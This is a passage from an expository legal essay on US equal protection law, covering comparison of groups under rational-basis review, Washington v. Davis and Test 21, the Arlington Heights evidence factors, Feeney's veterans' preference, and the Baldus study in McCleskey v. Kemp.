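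The decisions are easier to reconcile in how they compare the groups than in how much evidence they require. If one accepts the Court's guesses about small television systems in *Beach* and about diagnosis in *Heller*, the reasons in those cases did not apply equally to the people treated better. White accepted no such guesses from the city of Cleburne. He asked for support in the record and found none. The justices seem to ask for such support because they suspect hostility. That suspicion came from the legislative record in *Moreno* and from the breadth of the amendment in *Romer*.

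Marshall was therefore probably right that the Court did more in *Cleburne* than it said. But the Court has since denied that a second test exists, and it has never said when one would apply. A lawyer can show that each of the government's reasons fails when compared with what the government allows elsewhere, and hope the judge becomes suspicious, but cannot insist on a stricter test on the ground that the affected group is unpopular or disabled.

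### Skrmetti and B. P. J.

The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Skrmetti* tried something close to White's method. Tennessee had said that puberty blockers and hormones were too risky for minors with gender dysphoria. The plaintiffs replied that the drugs carry comparable risks for minors who may still take them for other conditions, so risk could not explain the ban. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this might be true, but that the drugs might also be riskier when used to treat gender dysphoria, and that under rational-basis review this possibility was enough. He quoted the test from *Beach* and contrasted Tennessee's law with those in *Cleburne* and *Romer*, where the record or the breadth of the law had left no rational explanation.

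Tennessee could point to its legislature's findings about sterility and later regret, and to doubts that health authorities in Finland, Sweden and England had expressed about the evidence for these treatments. *Skrmetti* shows that an unresolved scientific dispute will usually defeat the comparison, because the state can argue that the two groups of patients may differ. Because Tennessee had this support, the case doesn't show how the Court would treat a similar law with no supporting evidence in the record.

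The level of review also depended on how Roberts grouped the patients. The plaintiffs argued that the law discriminated against transgender people as well as by sex. Roberts answered that only transgender minors seek the drugs for gender dysphoria, but both transgender and other minors seek them for the permitted conditions. He took this reasoning from *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), which held that a state insurance program could exclude pregnancy without classifying by sex, because the people who were not pregnant included women. *Supreme Court Gets Equal Protection Question Right in Skrmetti*, an approving commentary from Bloomberg Government, called the Skrmetti decision a roadmap for policymakers and advised them to classify people by some other category if they want their laws to survive. This advice has limits, since the Court said the analysis would change if the classification were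 a pretext for discrimination.

In the sports case, *B. P. J.*, both sides claimed the principle of similar treatment. West Virginia (2025) opened the equal protection part of its brief by arguing that its law treats similarly situated students equally. The Supreme Court majority largely agreed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a state may treat all biological males alike and all biological females alike because males and females generally differ in strength and speed. Justice Sotomayor instead compared transgender girls like B. P. J. with other girls. B. P. J. said that a transgender girl who has taken puberty blockers and hormones, and has never gone through male puberty, has no athletic advantage from her sex at birth. If so, the state's reasons for excluding boys do not apply to her, and she is similarly situated to the other girls.

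Kavanaugh used the method of comparison against the plaintiffs by imagining two boys of the same size, strength and speed, one of whom identifies as female. The plaintiffs would admit the one who identifies as female to the girls' team and let the school exclude the other, so their line could not rest on physical ability alone. Sotomayor replied that the state's concern was the advantage that comes from being born male, not athletic ability in general. In her view, a short, slow boy still has that advantage, while B. P. J. might not. Her answer works only if the medical claim is true, which Kavanaugh considered unsettled. He held that the states would win even if it were.

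The Court left open the level of review for a law that does classify by transgender status. Three justices had already supported rational-basis review in *Skrmetti*. One of them, Thomas, repeated the point in *B. P. J.* and cited *Heller*, comparing gender dysphoria to mental illness. Sotomayor relied instead on considerations like Marshall's, namely a history of discrimination and a trait unrelated to a person's ability to contribute to society.

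*B. P. J.* also casts some doubt on the remedy in *Cleburne*. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that courts do not entertain as-applied challenges under intermediate scrutiny or rational-basis review. But in *Cleburne*, the Court applied rational-basis review in 1985 and struck down the city's permit requirement only as applied to one home. The majority in *B. P. J.* did not discuss this conflict. Kavanaugh's allowance for an "especially large subclass" offers one way around it, since a subclass containing nine-tenths of the people covered by a law is certainly large. But a person who belongs to a small subclass and concedes that the law is valid for everyone else will now find it hard to rely on *Cleburne*.

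## Judging a neutral rule with unequal results: Washington v. Davis

The ordinance in *Cleburne* named the group it burdened, so the city had to defend the distinction. If a written test for police recruits doesn't mention any group, but black applicants fail it far more often than white ones, a court has to decide whether those results alone require the government to justify the test. The Supreme Court had not clearly answered this question before 1976.

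### Swimming pools and civil service exams

In 1962, Jackson, Mississippi, ran five public swimming pools, four for white people and one for black people. After federal courts held the city's segregation unconstitutional, Jackson integrated its parks, golf courses and zoo, but closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. Black residents sued, arguing that the council had done this to avoid integration. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the city.

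Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Court had never struck down a law under the Equal Protection Clause solely because of the motives of the people who voted for it. He thought that judges can't easily tell which of many motives lay behind a group's decision, and that striking down a law for its motives is rather futile because the legislature could pass it again for different reasons. He read earlier cases that had seemed to depend on motive as cases about effect, and closing the pools had the same effect on everyone, since nobody could use them.

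After losing *Palmer*, civil rights lawyers could argue from its reasoning that if effects matter more than motives, a rule with racially unequal effects may be unconstitutional whatever its motive. *Ideological Drift and the Forgotten History of Intent* (Eyer, 2016) shows that this roughly reversed the two sides' positions after *Brown*. Southern school districts had then used neutral-looking pupil assignment rules to keep their schools segregated, and older doctrine prevented courts from striking down a law for its discriminatory intent. Challenges based on effects did little good, because a district could defeat them by admitting a few black pupils. The justices most committed to racial equality therefore worked to make discriminatory intent a ground for striking down laws. They succeeded in 1964, but *Palmer* threatened that achievement.

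Black's opinion suggested that a discriminatory purpose was not enough to strike down a neutral law. Whether challengers have to prove such a purpose is a separate question, and several lower courts were holding at the time that they did not.

*Discriminatory Purpose* (Lambert, 1977) describes the two steps these courts followed in public employment cases. The challenger first showed that a test or other requirement excluded a substantially larger proportion of black applicants. The employer then had to prove that the requirement was related to job performance. If it could not, it lost, even if its intentions were good. The courts took this method from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court decision interpreting Title VII. Until 1972 Title VII did not cover government employers, so a rejected police applicant had to rely on the Constitution. Judges were reluctant to give that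 applicant less protection than someone turned away by a private company. Lambert considered this a weak reason for reading a statute's standard into the Fourteenth Amendment. Courts also used an impact test outside employment, where they could not ask whether a rule was related to job performance.

### The results of Test 21

*Washington v. Davis* began in 1970 as a suit by black police officers in Washington, D.C., over promotions. Two rejected black applicants, George Harley and John Sellers, joined it to challenge the department's recruiting. Their case centered on Test 21, which applicants needed a score of 40 out of 80 to pass. The federal Civil Service Commission had written the test for general use in government jobs, without the police department's involvement. The questions covered vocabulary, proverbs, analogies and short reading passages. In one, applicants had to identify what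 a steamship has that corresponds to a canoe's paddle (a propeller).

In the appeals court's decision, *Davis v. Washington* (1975), Judge Spottswood Robinson gave the failure rates for people who took the test in the city from 1968 through 1971. The pass rates and ratios are calculated from those failure rates.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
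| Failed | 57% | 13% | 4.4 |
| Passed | 43% | 87% | 0.49 |

The figures for white applicants include members of other minorities. Black applicants were more than four times as likely as white applicants to fail, but white applicants were about twice as likely to pass. The ratios differ so much because few white applicants failed, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. If 4 percent of one group and 1 percent of another failed a test, the failure ratio would be 4, even though the groups' pass rates would be 96 and 99 percent.

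The two ratios are easy to confuse. Lambert wrote that white applicants passed Test 21 at four times the black rate, which is impossible because the black pass rate was 43 percent, and four times that is 172 percent. The four-fifths rule, a rough guide that federal agencies use under Title VII, compares pass rates. The ratio of pass rates here is 0.49, far below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

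The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, looked mainly at whom the department hired. Since August 1969, 44 percent of its new recruits had been black. That was close to the black share of people aged 20 to 29 within 50 miles of the city, where the department concentrated its recruiting. The department had also made a sustained effort to attract black applicants, and hundreds of them had passed the test but never reported for duty. Gesell concluded that the test played only a small part in limiting black recruitment, and he ruled for the city.

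Robinson looked at who passed the test because he reasoned that a recruiting drive can raise the number of black officers even while the test rejects black applicants at a high rate. From January to early September 1970, black people made up 72 percent of those who took the test in the city, 56 percent of those who passed and 55 percent of the new officers. Applicants who never reported for duty could not explain that drop, because about half of those who passed in each race did not report.

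Both judges could be right about their figures. Suppose 720 of 1,000 applicants are black and 280 are white, the same proportions as in 1970. At the pass rates in the table, about 310 black applicants and 244 white applicants would pass, so 56 percent of those who pass would be black. A department can therefore hire mostly black recruits with a test that most black applicants fail, if enough black applicants take it. Gesell's figures described the department's hiring as a whole, and Robinson's described one step in it. The parties also disagreed about whether to compare the force with the population of the city or of the wider region, but Robinson thought neither comparison mattered.

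The judges also disagreed about the quality of the test. In 1967 David Futransky, a researcher at the Civil Service Commission, had compared recruits' scores with their marks at the police training school. Among black recruits, 78 percent of those who scored above 60 on Test 21 averaged more than 85 at the school, compared with 54 percent of those who scored between 40 and 51. The figures for white recruits were 92 and 63 percent. Gesell accepted this as proof that the test was useful.

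Robinson suspected that the study showed only that people who do well on one written test do well on another. Nobody who scored below 40 had ever entered the school, so the study couldn't show how they would have done. Nobody failed the school, because instructors helped anyone who struggled until he passed. Futransky had found no significant correlation between marks at the school and later performance as an officer. Robinson held that the city had not justified the test and said that the city's good-faith recruiting was irrelevant.

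Judge Robb, dissenting, thought the connection was common sense. A police officer has to understand regulations, write clear reports and testify in court. He attached a copy of Test 21 to his opinion and said he could not believe that someone who got half of it wrong was qualified.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on a ground the city had not raised. The city had apparently accepted the *Griggs* standard and argued only that Robinson had misapplied it. Justice White, who had dissented in *Palmer*, wrote for the majority that it was plain error to use the Title VII standard in a constitutional case at all.

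Justice White started from the Court's precedents. The Court had held in 1880 that a state may not exclude black people from juries. But a jury, or even a series of juries, may fail to match the racial makeup of the community without violating the Constitution. A defendant has to show that officials deliberately excluded jurors of his race. In *Keyes v. School District No. 1* (1973), a case about Denver's schools, the Court had said that the difference between unlawful segregation and schools that happen to be mostly black or mostly white is "purpose or intent to segregate". White also cited a 1972 case in which the Court had rejected a challenge to welfare rules based only on their unequal racial effects.

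*Palmer* was hard to reconcile with this account, so White read it narrowly. He wrote that it held only that evidence about the councilmen's motives could not discredit the city's legitimate reasons for closing its pools, and that it did not involve a law with neutral purposes and unequal results. In a footnote, he added that if *Palmer* suggested that purpose is generally irrelevant, other decisions contradicted it. White therefore rejected the idea that courts should ignore motives, and he required challengers to prove a discriminatory one.

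Unequal impact could still be evidence of a discriminatory purpose. If no black person ever serves on a jury in a county with many eligible black residents, the pattern is very hard to explain without race, and the state must then show that neutral procedures produced it. But White held that impact alone does not trigger strict scrutiny. In a footnote, he listed more than a dozen lower-court decisions and said the Court disagreed with them to the extent that they had treated proof of purpose as unnecessary.

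White then imagined that everyone who failed Test 21, black and white, had sued together because the city treated them worse than the people who passed. He thought they would almost certainly have lost, since the city may prefer recruits who read and write well. In the terms of *Royster Guano*, people who pass and people who fail differ in a way that matters for choosing police officers. White did not see how Harley and Sellers, the two rejected applicants, could have a better claim than a white applicant with the same score merely because many other black applicants had also failed.

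This argument assumes that the test measures something police work requires, an assumption Robinson had refused to make. But under rational-basis review, the government does not have to prove much. White thought it "untenable" that the Constitution would prevent a government from trying modestly to raise its employees' communication skills, and that aim was enough to justify a neutral test.

He also declined to infer a hidden purpose from the failure rates, citing evidence that Robinson had set aside: the recruiting drive, the growing number of black officers and the test's connection with the training program. That evidence is much more relevant to purpose than to impact, because a department trying to keep black people out would be unlikely to encourage them to apply.

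Finally, White argued that a rule invalidating neutral laws, "absent compelling justification", whenever they burdened one race more than another might threaten a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory and licensing laws. He cited an article that listed sales taxes, bail schedules, utility rates and bridge tolls among the vulnerable measures. He thought legislators should decide whether to extend the impact standard beyond the areas where statutes already applied it.

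The worry is reasonable, but White overstated the rule he was rejecting. The lower courts in the employment cases had required employers to show that a test was related to the job, which an employer with a good test could do. They had not required a compelling justification. Still, job-relatedness has no obvious equivalent for a bridge toll. A flat toll takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, so it burdens black drivers more if they are poorer on average. The city could lower the toll, offer discounts to poor drivers or pay for the bridge from property taxes, but a judge would have no comparable standard for deciding which of these the Constitution required.

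### Stevens and Brennan

Seven justices joined the constitutional part of White's opinion, and the other two did not address the issue. No justice in *Davis* argued that unequal results alone should be enough to violate equal protection.

Justice Stevens joined the majority but thought the line between purpose and impact was "not nearly as bright, and perhaps not quite as critical" as readers might assume. He wrote that the best evidence of intent is often what happened, since the law normally presumes that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. He thought it unrealistic to make a victim of discrimination uncover what officials were thinking, or to strike down a sound law because one person who voted for it had a bad motive. His example was a law drafting clergymen into the army, which should not fail because an atheist voted for it.

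Stevens saw no practical difference between a purpose standard and an impact standard when the disproportion is extreme. He cited *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), where Alabama had redrawn the boundaries of Tuskegee so that virtually all black voters fell outside the city. His observation fits that case well but is less helpful for Test 21, because officials who keep using a test after seeing its results can foresee who will fail it. If foreseeing a result always counted as intending it, the purpose standard would become an impact standard. Stevens evidently did not mean that, since he agreed that some disproportionate impact does not raise a constitutional issue.

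Justice Stevens voted to uphold Test 21 for somewhat different reasons than White. He gave no weight to the recruiting drive and said that good faith could not save the test if it were otherwise invalid. He relied on the obvious relevance of reading to police work and on the test's use throughout the federal government. Because applicants to one city's police force were a small fraction of everyone who had taken the test, he considered their results weak evidence of whether it was neutral.

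White's majority also held that Test 21 met the statutory standards the parties had argued over, because it predicted success in training. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented from this holding. Brennan pointed out that every recruit eventually learned the course material, so a higher mark at the school did not show that a recruit was easier to train or would make a better officer. He argued that an employer could otherwise justify any verbal test by giving another verbal test at the end of a course. The Civil Service Commission, which had written Test 21, told the Court that the evidence was incomplete. It wanted the case sent back for proof that the school's exams measured what recruits had learned and that the course was relevant to the job.

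Brennan seems right about the evidence. Futransky had found that Test 21 predicted job performance for white officers but not for black ones. If that result was reliable, the same score meant different things for the two groups, which is a serious problem for a test that determines who is hired. But this objection is about the test's quality, and White's constitutional holding would have been the same for a fairly poor test, as long as a legislature could rationally think it useful.

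### Critics of the purpose rule

Charles Lawrence (1987), in *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection*, reports that civil rights advocates almost unanimously condemned *Davis*. One main objection was that the rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because officials can easily hide a bad motive and nearly always find a neutral reason. The other was that racial inequality injures people whatever officials had in mind. For example, being shut out of an all-white suburb harms a family even if the zoning board was thinking about property values.

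Lawrence added that past intentional discrimination had produced the unequal results in *Davis* itself. Washington segregated its public schools until *Bolling* in 1954. An applicant who grew up in the city and was 25 in 1970 would have been about nine at the time. Robinson, too, had traced the failure rates mainly to segregated schools. Robb answered that this history was deplorable but did not make someone who failed the test a qualified officer. His answer is much stronger if the test measures a necessary skill. Either way, under White's approach the government's responsibility for the schools has no bearing on whether its test is constitutional.

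Lawrence's own proposal widened the search for motives to include unconscious ones. He argued that the Court was wrong to sort decisions into intentional and unintentional discrimination, because much racial bias is unconscious. People repress beliefs they are ashamed of, as Freud held, and they absorb stereotypes from their culture without being explicitly taught them. Since judges can't examine an official's unconscious, Lawrence proposed that they examine the decision's "cultural meaning" instead. If most people would understand the decision in racial terms, a court should presume that race influenced the officials, who belong to the same culture, and apply strict scrutiny.

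Lawrence answered White's fear about taxes and tolls with the example of a higher bus fare, which he did not think people would see as a statement about race even if it burdened black riders more. He thought Test 21 was different for two reasons. First, police officers hold authority and may use force, and black Americans had long experience of police forces that controlled them more than they protected them. Second, the test measured verbal skill, which people tend to equate with intelligence, so the results would seem to confirm an old myth that black people are less intelligent. Officials who unconsciously believed the myth might have trusted the test too much, felt relief rather than concern about whom it excluded, or never considered what the city would gain from more black officers.

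All of this is possible, and a search for deliberate discrimination would miss this kind of bias. The argument is weakest where it infers the cause of a decision from what the public would think of it. The Commission wrote Test 21 for use across the federal government, so its cultural meaning in a police department in a largely black city is poor evidence of why anyone adopted it. Lawrence also conceded that different groups may interpret the same decision differently. He suggested counting only meanings widely shared in the dominant culture, though he was not certain this was satisfactory. His test seems better at identifying which unequal results insult people than at finding out what officials believed.

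*Discriminatory Intent and the Taming of Brown* (Strauss 1989) attacked the intent test as incoherent. One natural way to judge whether race influenced the city's use of Test 21 is to ask whether it would have kept the test if the results had been reversed, with 57 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of black applicants failing. But that city would have had a very different history, probably with different schools and different people in charge, so there may be no fact about what its officials would have done. A similar problem led to disagreement in *Skrmetti* about how to imagine changing a patient's sex while holding other things fixed.

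Some questions about purpose still make sense. If a council member says that she wants to keep black families out, we can identify her purpose without imagining another city. Tuskegee's boundaries were also hard to explain except as an attempt to exclude black people. The question is least clear in cases like *Davis*, where officials used a standard test and nobody alleged that they had intended to exclude anyone.

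### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the purpose rule mostly developed White's arguments. As Lawrence summarizes them, an impact rule would endanger too many laws, place the burden of a remedy on people who had done nothing wrong, and require judges to take race into account explicitly. It would also make judges choose between racial equality and other social goals. Paul Brest, whom Lawrence cites, doubted that courts could administer a general rule against harmful results.

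The argument about judges' competence is strong for taxes and tolls, but weaker for hiring. Courts had been reviewing employment tests under *Griggs* for five years, and judges regularly hear expert testimony on factual questions such as whether a test predicts performance. However, the Equal Protection Clause contains no separate rule for employment. A court that adopted a constitutional impact standard for police exams would have had to explain why the standard did not also apply to sales taxes. Congress could limit a statute to employment, as it had done in Title VII.

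White was right that a fair test does not become unfair to one applicant because of how other members of that applicant's race performed, but this argument from individual rights assumes that the test is fair. Harley and Sellers were also questioning that assumption, and very unequal failure rates might be a good reason for a judge to examine it more carefully. A white applicant who failed would also benefit if the city had to drop a useless test. In *Davis*, the Court denied all of these applicants a constitutional right to that closer examination.

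Even some supporters of examining motives were uneasy about how the Court did it. John Hart Ely, whom Lawrence calls the first advocate of the motive test, wrote in 1978 that its effect "has been in each case to deny the constitutional claim". Eyer suggests that the Court's liberals had supported intent as a tool against segregation for so long that they were slow to notice when it became a barrier. They generally did not argue that a bad purpose should be sufficient but not necessary to strike down a law, though they could have.

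The rule could also help challengers. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Court struck down a provision of Alabama's constitution that took the vote from people convicted of crimes of "moral turpitude". The wording was neutral, but Alabama had adopted it to disenfranchise black people, and it still had an unequal effect. The challenge would have been much harder to win if the Court had followed Black's reasoning in *Palmer* and refused to consider motives.

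## Proving discriminatory purpose

After *Davis*, anyone challenging a facially neutral rule had to prove a discriminatory purpose, but Justice White had given little guidance on how to prove one. Less than a year later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), Justice Lewis Powell listed the kinds of evidence a court should consider.

### A refused rezoning

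In 1970, 27 of the 64,000 residents of Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, were black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 townhouses there for people with low and moderate incomes, using a federal subsidy that required a plan for racially integrated housing. The village allowed only single-family houses on the site, so the developer asked it to rezone the land. Large crowds came to three public meetings, where some speakers addressed what people called the "social issue" of bringing such housing to the area. The village board refused the request by 6 votes to 1.

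The developer and several individuals sued. The trial judge found that the board had wanted to protect property values and its zoning plan. An appeals court accepted this finding but ruled against the village because of the refusal's effect on black people in a segregated region. Under *Davis*, such an effect was not enough by itself, so Powell looked for evidence of purpose.

Powell required the plaintiffs to prove only that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor" in the refusal. Race did not have to be the only reason, or even the main one, because officials usually balance many considerations and it is often impossible to identify a dominant one. He then listed several sources of evidence but did not claim that the list was complete.

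| Evidence | What would suggest a discriminatory purpose | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A pattern that only race can explain | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing |
| Historical background | Earlier official acts meant to discriminate | Powell pointed to none |
| Sequence of events | Banning apartments on a site just after learning of an integrated project | The village had allowed only houses there since its first zoning map in 1959 |
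| Procedure | Skipping or changing the usual steps | The usual steps, plus two extra hearings |
| Criteria | Refusing a proposal that the usual factors strongly favor | A policy, older than the proposal, of using apartments mainly to separate houses from commercial or industrial land |
| Official statements | Remarks in minutes, reports or, rarely, testimony | Minutes almost entirely about zoning |

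Two of these findings were open to dispute. Nobody had asked the village planner, the staff member responsible for zoning, for an opinion on the project. Powell called this "curious", but the plaintiffs had not shown what part the planner normally played. The plaintiffs also argued that the village had not always followed its policy on apartments. The appeals court agreed that the village had been somewhat inconsistent, but noted that the board had turned down other projects on the same ground. Powell contrasted this with a case from Lawton, Oklahoma, where the city had refused to allow low-income apartments on a site surrounded by land zoned for apartments, and two of its planning directors testified that there was no zoning reason to refuse.

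The trial judge acknowledged that some residents who spoke against the project might have been hostile to minorities, but he did not attribute their motives to the Arlington Heights board, which relied on zoning rules it had applied before. In *Cleburne*, eight years later, the neighbors' fears counted against the city because the council had relied on them.

Most of the factors on Powell's list are meant to identify officials who depart from their normal behavior. They work less well against a town that has kept apartments out for decades, because it can refuse an integrated project without changing its zoning map, procedure or criteria. A challenger would then need evidence of why the town adopted the policy.

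Justices Marshall and Brennan accepted the list but wanted to send the case back for the appeals court to apply it. White, who had written *Davis*, also wanted to send the case back but saw no need for a list. They had a point about fairness, because the plaintiffs had gone to trial before *Davis* on the theory that a discriminatory effect was enough, and then lost for not proving purpose. The trial judge had also forbidden them to ask board members why they voted as they did. Powell found no error in this, because courts generally avoid questioning officials about their motives. Challengers therefore have to rely mostly on documents and the order of events.

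### Who must prove what

A challenger who proves that race was a motivating factor can still lose. Powell explained in a footnote that such proof would have shifted the burden to the village to show that it would have refused the rezoning even if it had not considered race. If the village had shown this, the plaintiffs could no longer have blamed discrimination for the loss of the housing. The village never had to meet this burden because the plaintiffs did not prove that race was a motivating factor.

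If the minutes had recorded two of the six trustees in the majority saying that they wanted to keep black families out, a court could easily have found that race was a motivating factor. The village might have replied that it had refused similar projects for expensive apartments, and that the board would still have refused this one by 4 to 3 if those two trustees had switched their votes. The plaintiffs could have answered that the two might have persuaded others. If the judge couldn't tell who was right, the village would have lost.

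This second step requires courts to decide what officials would have done in circumstances that never existed, and Strauss doubted that such questions always have answers. Shifting the burden of proof does not remove that difficulty, but it means the government loses when the answer is uncertain, which seems fair once someone has proved that race played a part.

### Foreseeing harm and seeking it

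Powell's list is most useful when officials may be hiding their purpose. The problem is different when a law will obviously harm one group but legislators appear to want it for another reason.

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years and took several civil service exams to get a better job. The state ranked passing applicants by score, but it put all veterans above all nonveterans, and veterans kept this preference for life. For a single vacancy, the hiring agency saw only the top three names. In 1971 Feeney earned the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference moved her down to sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a lower-scoring veteran.

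In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against Feeney's challenge to the state's veterans' preference. Over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Women had never faced a military draft, and from 1948 to 1967 federal law capped them at 2 percent of enlisted personnel. Feeney relied on the Equal Protection Clause because she could not easily use Title VII, which protects veterans' preferences.

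Justice Potter Stewart first asked whether "veteran" was just another word for "man" in this law. He decided that it was not, because the law also disadvantaged many men. Justice Stevens wrote in a concurring opinion that it disadvantaged 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women. The law was therefore neutral as to sex, and Feeney had to prove a discriminatory purpose.

Feeney had already conceded that the veterans' preference was not a pretext for discriminating against women. She argued that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do, a presumption Stevens had cited in *Davis*. Stewart agreed that legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But he held that discriminatory purpose required the legislature to have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. Under this definition, an agency does not have a discriminatory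 purpose merely because it knows that the scoring model it adopts will reject more women.

Foreseeability still counts as evidence. Stewart wrote in a footnote that when harm to a group is this inevitable, a court can reasonably draw a strong inference that the legislature wanted it. But he called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and thought the law's history outweighed this one. Massachusetts had adopted the preference in 1896 for Civil War veterans, most of them past middle age. Only 32 of the 2,804 people who applied for civil service jobs that year were veterans, so the law had little effect on women at first. Later legislatures extended the preference to veterans of new wars, and in 1943 to women in auxiliary military units.

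Marshall argued in dissent that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another. The federal government and about 41 states only added points to veterans' exam scores, usually 5 or 10, which would have left someone like Feeney with a chance. He thought that when foreseeable harm is so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He also noted that until 1971 the law had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", in practice mostly low-grade clerical and secretarial jobs. Stewart replied that legislators had included the exemption only to avoid outlawing an older practice of hiring for some jobs by sex.

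The exemption is stronger evidence than Stewart allowed, because it suggests that legislators had considered how the preference would affect women and protected only the jobs they thought suited women. But they could have done so out of indifference to women's careers or a wish to limit them, and only the wish to limit them meets Stewart's definition. That definition leaves a legislature free to choose the most harmful way of reaching a legitimate goal, as long as the harm is not one of its reasons for the choice.

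*Feeney* left the requirement of intent "virtually useless as a test of race and gender discrimination", according to *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983), a law review article. That description is nearly right for laws whose harm officials foresee and accept, but too strong for cases with revealing statements or a suspicious sequence of events. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), for example, challengers won by showing what the drafters of Alabama's voting rule had wanted. Counting wins and losses would not settle the matter, because lawyers tend not to bring cases they expect to lose. Plaintiffs could win a fair share of the cases they file even if the standard kept most victims out of court.

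### Proof from numbers alone

In *Arlington Heights*, Powell allowed that an unequal impact is occasionally so stark that it proves discriminatory purpose by itself. One of his examples was *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required laundry owners to get a permit to operate in a wooden building. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the city refused permits to all of the more than 200 Chinese owners who applied and granted them to all but one of the white applicants. The Tuskegee case, *Gomillion*, was almost as extreme. The new city boundary excluded 395 of 400 black voters and no white ones.

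Courts accept much weaker statistical evidence in jury selection cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Mexican Americans' share of a Texas county's population was about twice their share of the people summoned for grand jury duty. That disparity was enough to require an explanation from the state, and the state failed to give an adequate one. In a 1970 case, a ratio of 1.6 to 1 for black residents had been enough.

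A challenger in a jury case must show that the excluded people are a recognizable group, that the group is substantially underrepresented, and that the selection procedure is open to abuse. The state must then show that neutral criteria produced the gap, and cannot simply deny that its officials discriminated.

Statistics help show discriminatory purpose mainly by ruling out chance. Suppose a county is 80 percent Mexican American and picks 100 residents at random for jury service. On average, 80 of them will be Mexican American, with a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). A result of 40 would be ten standard deviations below the average, which is practically impossible by luck. This doesn't prove discrimination, because a smaller share of Mexican Americans might meet the legal requirements for service, such as citizenship and literacy. But the state knows how it chose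 people, so it is reasonable to make the state explain the result.

### The Baldus study

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during the robbery of a furniture store, and he received a death sentence. He argued that race had influenced it. His evidence was a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. These were the results before any adjustment for differences between the cases:

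| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

The victim's race mattered most. Defendants charged with killing white people received the death penalty in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those charged with killing black people. Black defendants overall received it less often than white defendants, at 4 percent against 7 percent, because most of them were charged with killing other black people. The rate for black defendants was 22 percent when the victim was white and 1 percent when the victim was black, but only about 13 percent of them were charged with killing a white person, so their average was about 4 percent.

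The killings of white people might have been worse crimes on average, as the state's expert suggested. The researchers therefore collected data on 230 other factors that might explain the sentences. In a model that controlled for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, but only 1.1 times as high when the defendant was black.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Supreme Court took this to mean that a death sentence was "4.3 times as likely" when the victim was white, but the 4.3 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 percent of defendants with black victims received a death sentence, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.3 gives odds of 1.075 for defendants with white victims, which is a chance of about 52 percent, or 2.6 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the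 ratio of the chances only when death sentences are rare.

The effect of the victim's race was largest where juries had a real choice. Whatever the victim's race, almost no defendants received a death sentence for the least serious murders, and nearly all did for the worst. In the middle range, which according to Baldus included McCleskey's case, 34 percent of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14 percent of those with black victims.

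### Why the Court found the study insufficient

The trial judge had rejected the study, partly because the data were incomplete and adding 20 more variables weakened the result. The Supreme Court assumed the statistics were valid but still ruled against McCleskey, 5 to 4. Powell, again writing for the majority, reasoned that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his case acted with discriminatory purpose. A statewide study could show only a risk that race had affected some sentences. One of McCleskey's own experts had testified that statistics could not establish whether race had affected a given sentence.

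The Court had accepted statistics as proof of discriminatory purpose in jury-selection cases, but Powell gave several reasons for treating sentencing differently.

- A jury commission applies a short list of fixed requirements to everyone. A jury deciding on a death sentence may consider anything relevant about the crime or the defendant's life, so it is much harder to find two cases that should have come out the same way.
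- One commission makes many choices, and a pattern in them reveals something about that commission. The Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of different juries, none of which was responsible for what the others did.
- A commission can explain its choices in court. Jurors may not testify about why they reached a verdict, and Powell thought it improper to make prosecutors defend old decisions years later.

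Powell also demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that officials had abused their discretion, since criminal justice depends on it. McCleskey also argued that Georgia itself was discriminating by keeping the death penalty. Powell cited *Feeney* and rejected this argument, since nothing showed that legislators had kept the penalty because of its racial effects.

Powell also worried that if McCleskey won, other prisoners might bring similar claims against their prison terms, or rely on studies suggesting that juries treat attractive defendants more leniently. He thought legislatures were better placed to evaluate this kind of evidence.

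### The dissents

Justice Harry Blackmun focused his answer to the equal protection argument on prosecutors instead of juries. The same district attorney had run the office in Fulton County, where McCleskey was tried, for 18 years. He had no guidelines for when his assistants should seek the death penalty, and he did not require them to record their reasons or tell him which cases they had chosen. From 1973 to 1979, the county charged 17 people with killing police officers, but only two of the cases reached a sentencing hearing on the death penalty. McCleskey was sentenced to death, and the other defendant, who had killed a black officer, received a life sentence.

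Blackmun thought that this evidence, together with the Baldus study, met all three requirements from *Castaneda*, and that the state should therefore have had to explain the pattern. A year earlier, in *Batson v. Kentucky*, the Court had required prosecutors to explain their decisions when they appeared to be removing jurors because of race. Powell distinguished *Batson* because it concerned a prosecutor's own recent acts, not the past conduct of scores of prosecutors.

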